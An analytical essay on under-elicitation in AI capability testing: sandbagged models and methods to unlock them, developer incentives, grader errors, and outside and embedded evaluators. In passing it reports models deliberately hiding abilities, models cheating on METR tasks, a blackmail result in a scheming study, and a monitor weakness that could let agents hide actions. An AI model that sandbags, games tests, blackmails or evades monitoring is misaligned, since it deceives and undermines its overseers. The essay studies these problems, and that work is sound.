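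Training also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 percentage points. In one model that hid an ability, the cue raised the score by 13 points and training raised it by about 35, so the training must have taught the model something as well as unlocking the hidden ability. In noughts and crosses, an extreme example, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. The testers also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which would tend to inflate the result. A score after training can therefore overstate what a model could do before, although it may still be a fair guide to what someone able to train the model could get from it.

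More recent work gives less reason to rely on training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares several elicitation methods, partly on models that Hofstätter and colleagues prepared for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). The table gives percentage accuracy after each method. Researchers instructed the first two models to do badly and trained the other two to hide an ability. The training method used on the last model disrupts its internal workings more widely. The columns use different tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

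| Method | Mistral, instructed | Qwen, instructed | Mistral, trained | Mistral, trained and disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 31 | 68 | 50 | 25 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 16 | 73 | 51 | 28 |
| Random changes to the model | 33 | 56 | 16 | 0 |
| Training the whole model | 68 | 64 | 18 | 29 |
| Training a small added part | 65 | 57 | 21 | 34 |
| Niyigaba and colleagues' method | 71 | 70 | 52 | 39 |

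No familiar method was reliably best. On Qwen, worked examples did better than training, but on Mistral they lowered accuracy below the 24 per cent the model scored with no elicitation. Training was the best of the familiar methods on the first model and among the worst on the third. A tester who used only a favourite method could have reported anything from a complete failure to a substantial ability. Luck also mattered, since the results of training the whole Qwen model varied by about 19 points across five trials.

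Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which adjusts selected parts of the model, came first or second in every column. But they also applied the competing methods, like a therapist who supervises both arms of a trial. Taylor and colleagues recovered everything by training on one example, while the same general approach recovered little from the third model here. The methods' settings may have suited that model badly, or the tasks may have been less favourable, since Greenblatt and colleagues had found that multiple-choice questions needed far more examples. An independent team equally practised in all the methods could better rank them.

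Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, report higher rates with another way of altering a model's internal activity. They define recovery as the share of the gap between hidden and honest accuracy that a method closes. If a model scores 30 per cent when hiding its ability and 80 per cent when honest, a method that brings it to 70 per cent has a recovery of 80 per cent. Their main method succeeded in 28 of 33 runs on three small models, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. It failed on models with the wider kind of disruption. A second method fully restored those models, but it reuses their internal response to the secret cue.

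An outside evaluator would not normally have that cue. Even the main method requires comparing the model's activity when it is hiding an ability with its activity when it is not, so the tester must already have a way to get honest answers. The high recovery rates are good evidence that the abilities remained in the models and that the researchers understood something about how the hiding worked, but weaker evidence about what an outside evaluator could recover from an unfamiliar model.

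All of these experiments concern deliberate hiding, not the ordinary under-elicitation caused by a careless prompt or a harness that fails to retain information. Taylor and colleagues warn that the models they used may be easier to unlock than one that hid its ability for its own reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the most dependable methods need someone who can supply good answers or at least recognise them, and there may be no such person if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of every available expert.

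## Developers' tests of their own models for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a new model, an AI company may test whether the model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Several companies have set thresholds for these abilities and say they will add safeguards or hold back a release when a model reaches one. The company that sells the model usually runs the tests itself and judges whether the model has reached a threshold.

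In a therapy trial, skill and self-interest both push toward a better result. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer's skill tends to raise its model's score, but a high score can delay the release or make it more expensive, which gives the developer a reason to put in less effort. Its score may therefore be higher or lower than an outsider's.

A developer can underestimate its own model's dangerous capabilities without cheating. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on puzzle games, staff read through its attempts and found two faults in the harness. A team whose model does badly on a test of weapons knowledge has less reason to look for such faults, especially in the last week before a launch.

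### A model that could score 80

Suppose a model could score at most 80 on a test of some dangerous skill. The developer knows the model well enough to get it to score 75, but stops at 45. An outside evaluator knows the model less well but tries hard and gets it to score 60.

The developer could have beaten the outsider by 15 points, but its lack of effort lowered its score by 30, so it scored 15 points below the outsider. Someone who saw only the two scores and assumed that the developer was at least as skilled could infer a shortfall of at least 15 points, but could not tell that it was actually 30.

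Apart from luck, a model cannot get a valid score above its true ability. The scores of 45 and 60 therefore show that the ability is at least 60. Averaging them gives 52.5, which is lower than a score the model has already reached. Marking down the developer's figure for self-interest, as one might in a therapy trial, would move it even further from 80. The sensible rule is to treat the higher valid score as a minimum.

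The table shows what each score would imply if the developer had promised extra safeguards at various thresholds. The fourth column assumes that the outsider also has the developer's knowledge and so scores 75.

| Threshold | Developer's 45 | Outsider's 60 | Outsider with the developer's knowledge, 75 | True ability, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Below | Above | Above | Above |
| 70 | Below | Below | Above | Above |
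| 78 | Below | Below | Below | Above |
| 85 | Below | Below | Below | Below |

If the threshold is 50, the outsider's result is enough to show that the model exceeds it. If the threshold is 70, the developer and the outsider both wrongly conclude that the model is below it. Their agreement is weak reassurance, because the developer did not try to bring out the model's full capability and the outsider did not know how. Even the best feasible test gives the same answer for a threshold of 78 as for one of 85, so a careful company would act some way below the level it considers dangerous.

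Weak testing delays the discovery of a dangerous skill but does not hide the skill for ever. If the developer always draws out about 56 per cent of a model's ability, and the test has no maximum score, the developer's results will not reach 70 until the model's true ability is about 124. The outsider's results would reach 70 at about 93.

### When the higher score is wrong

The rule depends on the higher score being valid, and it may not be. A model can cheat by exploiting a flaw in the task or the marking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's first results implied that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours. A model can also score well because the test's questions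 and answers leaked into its training data, or because it found them online during the test.

Automated marking can also be wrong. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, sent 225 attacks to each of two models to test whether they would give harmful help. An automated marker counted 40 per cent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read these responses and found that none contained usable harmful content. The marker had often counted neatly structured refusals as successes. For GPT-4o, the same reading confirmed harmful content in 46 per cent of attacks, so the marker's error was much larger for one model than for the other.

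In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues built a set of tools around a very small model, and together they found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the handmade tools, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. The first result is accurate for the whole system and matters to anyone worried about what attackers could build, but it does not establish a minimum for what the model can do alone.

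Chance can also make the highest score misleading when there are many testers. If two equally good testers each have a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the higher of their scores will be 1.7 points too high on average. With 10 testers, the highest will be 4.6 points too high on average.

When checking whether a score is valid, a developer that hopes for a low one may look harder for cheating that raised it than for broken tools that lowered it. It would be fairer to examine the model's attempts equally closely whatever the score.

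### Low scores without falsification

A tester can get a low score without inventing or hiding any data. The table lists some ways to do this and how a reader might notice them.

| Choice | Why it lowers the score | What a full report would contain | Warning sign in a thinner report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few attempts | Real users can try again after a failure | Scores for one attempt and for several | One percentage, with no number of attempts |
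| Weak tools or a small budget | The model runs out of time or cannot check its work | The harness, the limits, and whether the score was still rising at the limit | Many failures from timeouts or badly formatted answers |
| No further training | Someone able to train the model could improve it at the task | Whether the testers trained it, on what and for how long | No mention of training, especially for a model that anyone can download |
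| Testing a version that refuses | Each refusal counts as a failure | The refusal rate, and the score of a version that does not refuse | A low score on harmful questions but a high one on harmless questions about the same science |

Extra attempts can greatly raise a model's score. A model that succeeds in 15 per cent of its attempts will succeed at least once in eight tries about 73 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of 10 tries, because someone could probably improve on a 10 per cent success rate easily. It later gave its models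 one attempt at AI research tasks.

Test results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. OpenAI's playbook cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks. Allowing a model to process 10 times as much text improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the largest limit tested. OpenAI says a report should describe such a result as a lower bound, and calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure".

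Refusals can hide a model's skill. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The released version scored 0 on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stop refusing and to get better at biology, after which it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20 per cent. A company could have reported the 0 accurately and still misled readers. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies report results from both before and after they add safety measures.

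All these choices also save time and money, so a report that mentions them doesn't show why the company made them. Comparing the test with the company's tests of commercial skills might help. If the company allows 10 attempts and builds a special harness for programming, but allows one attempt and no tools for virology, a lack of resources is a less convincing explanation. Whatever the motive, the low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

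### What developers disclose about elicitation

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard they had all helped to write. They chose reports with unusually detailed accounts of chemical and biological testing: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report fully or partly met the standard. None gave full details of elicitation or stated what results would have led the company to a different conclusion.

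The o3 report also shows how the format of a test can hide an improvement. On a multiple-choice version of a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version that required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. SecureBio publicly recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored the recommendation.

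Other companies disclosed less. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers eight developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described some of their elicitation methods, such as giving models extra attempts and tools, but OpenAI had not said which tests used certain others, such as further training and prompting. The institute found no mention of elicitation by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

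A company that says nothing about elicitation may still have done it well. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out details that could help attackers or competitors. They propose that such a company give the full details to an independent third party, which would state publicly whether the elicitation followed best practice. This seems a good compromise if the third party can judge what the company did not do as well as what it did.

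The clearest sign of weak elicitation is someone else getting a higher score with the same model on the same test. The AI Lab Watch post reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but METR had previously got 0.51. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test. Changing the tester therefore made about 10 times as much difference as changing the model.

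Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and the post's author assumes, without direct evidence, that this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse. Even if it was, Anthropic had no clear reason to want a low score, because skill at AI research is valuable to customers as well as potentially dangerous. A shortage of time is at least as likely to explain worse elicitation. The author also admits that the examples, which include the Meta security tests that Google's Project Naptime improved on, were "cherry-picked". The examples show that developers sometimes badly underestimate models, but not how large the underestimate usually is.

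AI companies' safety policies commonly include an intention to test models without underestimating their capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 such policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Even a policy that combined the best features of all 12 would have scored only 39 per cent on the analysis and evaluation of risk. Many of the promises used phrases such as "may consider", and seven companies scored zero for internal audit, which could in principle catch a testing team that had stopped too early.

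These scores compare what companies have promised, rather than what they do, with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company with a vague policy may test thoroughly, but outsiders would find it hard to say that it had broken its word.

Some companies give much more cause for concern than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with various outside testers. The index gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall.

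### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The gpt-oss study is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes try hard to find a dangerous skill. A company that releases a model for download cannot take it back or stop people from retraining it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to do what a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars might do. They used the company's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

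For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. They targeted this skill because it was furthest below expert level. The trained model improved substantially on many of the biology tests but was still worse than the experts at finding errors in procedures. It scored lower than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher.

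The security training raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Other methods added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. They also blocked websites containing solutions so that the model could not look up the answers.

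The comparison with other companies' downloadable models reverses the usual problem in therapy trials, where a therapy's proponents may provide better training for their own treatment and then credit the treatment with the difference. OpenAI gave the special training only to its own model, which should have made gpt-oss look unusually dangerous. It still turned out only slightly more capable in biology than the best of the others, which strengthens the finding that its release would add little risk.

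The study is less convincing on the model's absolute level of danger. OpenAI's framework labels a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained model did not reach High. It reached this conclusion partly because the model generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI had also placed below High. But o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI had not published the criteria it used to place o3 below High. A developer can elicit a model's skills thoroughly and still let its interests influence what it counts as dangerous.

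OpenAI let outsiders question its methods before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the seven recommendations about elicitation, including all four that METR considered urgent. METR was not satisfied with OpenAI's response to its request for clear criteria for a rating of High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but would not say what they were.

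METR's review was also limited, because OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 working days and METR had to show OpenAI its account before publishing it. METR says it removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model could do, since their harness was fairly simple and they had little training data. The study shows that a developer can use its best skills to look for danger even when it has a reason to hope there is none. But because the result allowed OpenAI to release the model, the study does not show what the company would have done with an unwelcome result.

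### When a high rating is useful

Companies have also published unwelcome results. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, and OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, a level above High, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's first chemical and biological threshold. A company whose tests were always weak enough to keep its models below its thresholds would not have reported these results.

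These ratings are good evidence about the models they cover, but weaker evidence that the companies rated earlier models correctly, because a capable enough model will cross a threshold even when the testing is mediocre. In the invented example, the developer that draws out only 56 per cent of a model's ability also eventually reports a dangerous model, but it does so late.

A high rating can be good publicity too. Riegler and colleagues recount that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic lost customers by giving access only to selected partners, but it also publicized how advanced its technology was. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found that it was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of 10 attempts.

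Two months later, a finding of danger became much more damaging to Anthropic. The US government barred foreigners from using two of the company's newer models, apparently after someone found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of June. Anthropic now stressed that the software flaws in question looked simple and that other public models could find them too. It may have been right both times, since the two statements were about different things, but each statement suited the company at the time.

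Outsiders can also have reasons to find danger. An organisation that warns about AI may attract more attention and funding if its tests produce alarming results, and some independent evaluators of crime-prevention programmes may have had similar motives for finding failure. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report by the UK AI Security Institute that criticised many tests of whether models scheme against people by secretly pursuing their own aims. The institute objected to anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known study, researchers at Anthropic kept closing off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. The lead author said he wanted a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risks.

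Persistence of this kind is a serious problem in a test of what a model tends to do, because how it behaves when left with few options may be a poor guide to how it ordinarily behaves. The problem is much less serious in a test of what a model can do. If a keen tester gets a model to break into a test network and the break-in works, the model can do it, however much the tester wanted that result. A tester's bias towards finding danger is therefore most likely to matter when an apparent success is not real, as when an automated marker counted refusals as harmful. Other people can check for this if the tester publishes enough detail.

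### Using the developer's knowledge without relying on its judgement

The European Union has tried to make good elicitation a duty. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that companies that follow the code comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both what potential misusers could do and how people will ordinarily use the model. They can use less advanced methods only if those methods conclusively rule out the risk.

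According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or signatories cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask for information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability.

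A developer that stopped at a score of 45 when it knew how to reach 75 would probably breach this duty, but the breach would be hard to prove. In the experiments with models trained to hide their abilities, no familiar elicitation method was reliably best, so a company could defend a weak method as a reasonable choice. A regulator could overcome this defence by getting a much higher score itself, but it would need skilled staff and access to the model.

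Outside evaluators can test a model better with the developer's help. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British institute says that independent evaluators need a version of the model that does not refuse, and that they need to be able to switch safeguards off and train the model further. It also asks for regular technical discussions with the company's most experienced testers about how to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI says in its playbook that it now gives outside evaluators specific guidance on this. It also says that METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, have had access to its models' private reasoning when they needed it.

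This resembles the therapy trials in which proponents of each treatment supervise their own arm. But those proponents want their treatment to do well, so they have good reason to supervise it properly. A developer that hopes its model will look safe could withhold its best advice from the outsider, who would have no way of knowing.

OpenAI partly solves this problem by asking evaluators to run at least one test of its models through Codex, the programming tool it sells. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to make its models perform well in Codex, so outside evaluators who use it benefit from the company's work on it. Codex may still be badly suited to some dangerous tasks, for example in biology, so evaluators should also try their own harnesses. If they publish results with and without the developer's guidance, readers can see how much the guidance helped.

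The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outsiders who check how a developer carried out its tests from those who use independent methods. METR's review of the gpt-oss study was of the first kind. Such a review is cheaper and makes full use of the developer's skill, but the developer still decides how hard to try. In the invented example, a reviewer might notice that the developer allowed only one attempt, but would not discover that the model could reach 60.

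### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. Employee-like access could help with under-elicitation, because evaluators inside the company could see which elicitation methods the developer knew and whether it used them.

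Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier OpenAI trial in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The company received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

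In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

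An outside evaluator's financial ties to the developer are another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator in Accenture's position might prefer a low score for much the same reasons as the developer, and it would then add expertise but not a different motive.

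Staff who talk to evaluators may also feel at risk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Evaluators who want to know whether a test was a serious effort depend on employees being willing to tell them when it was not.

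On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms give them much less access than an employee has. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. The publication terms are better in some respects. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

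Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. None of the four projects is mainly about whether OpenAI fully draws out dangerous skills. To detect under-elicitation, an evaluator would need the records of every test run, including abandoned ones, and the methods the company uses to get its best commercial scores. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.
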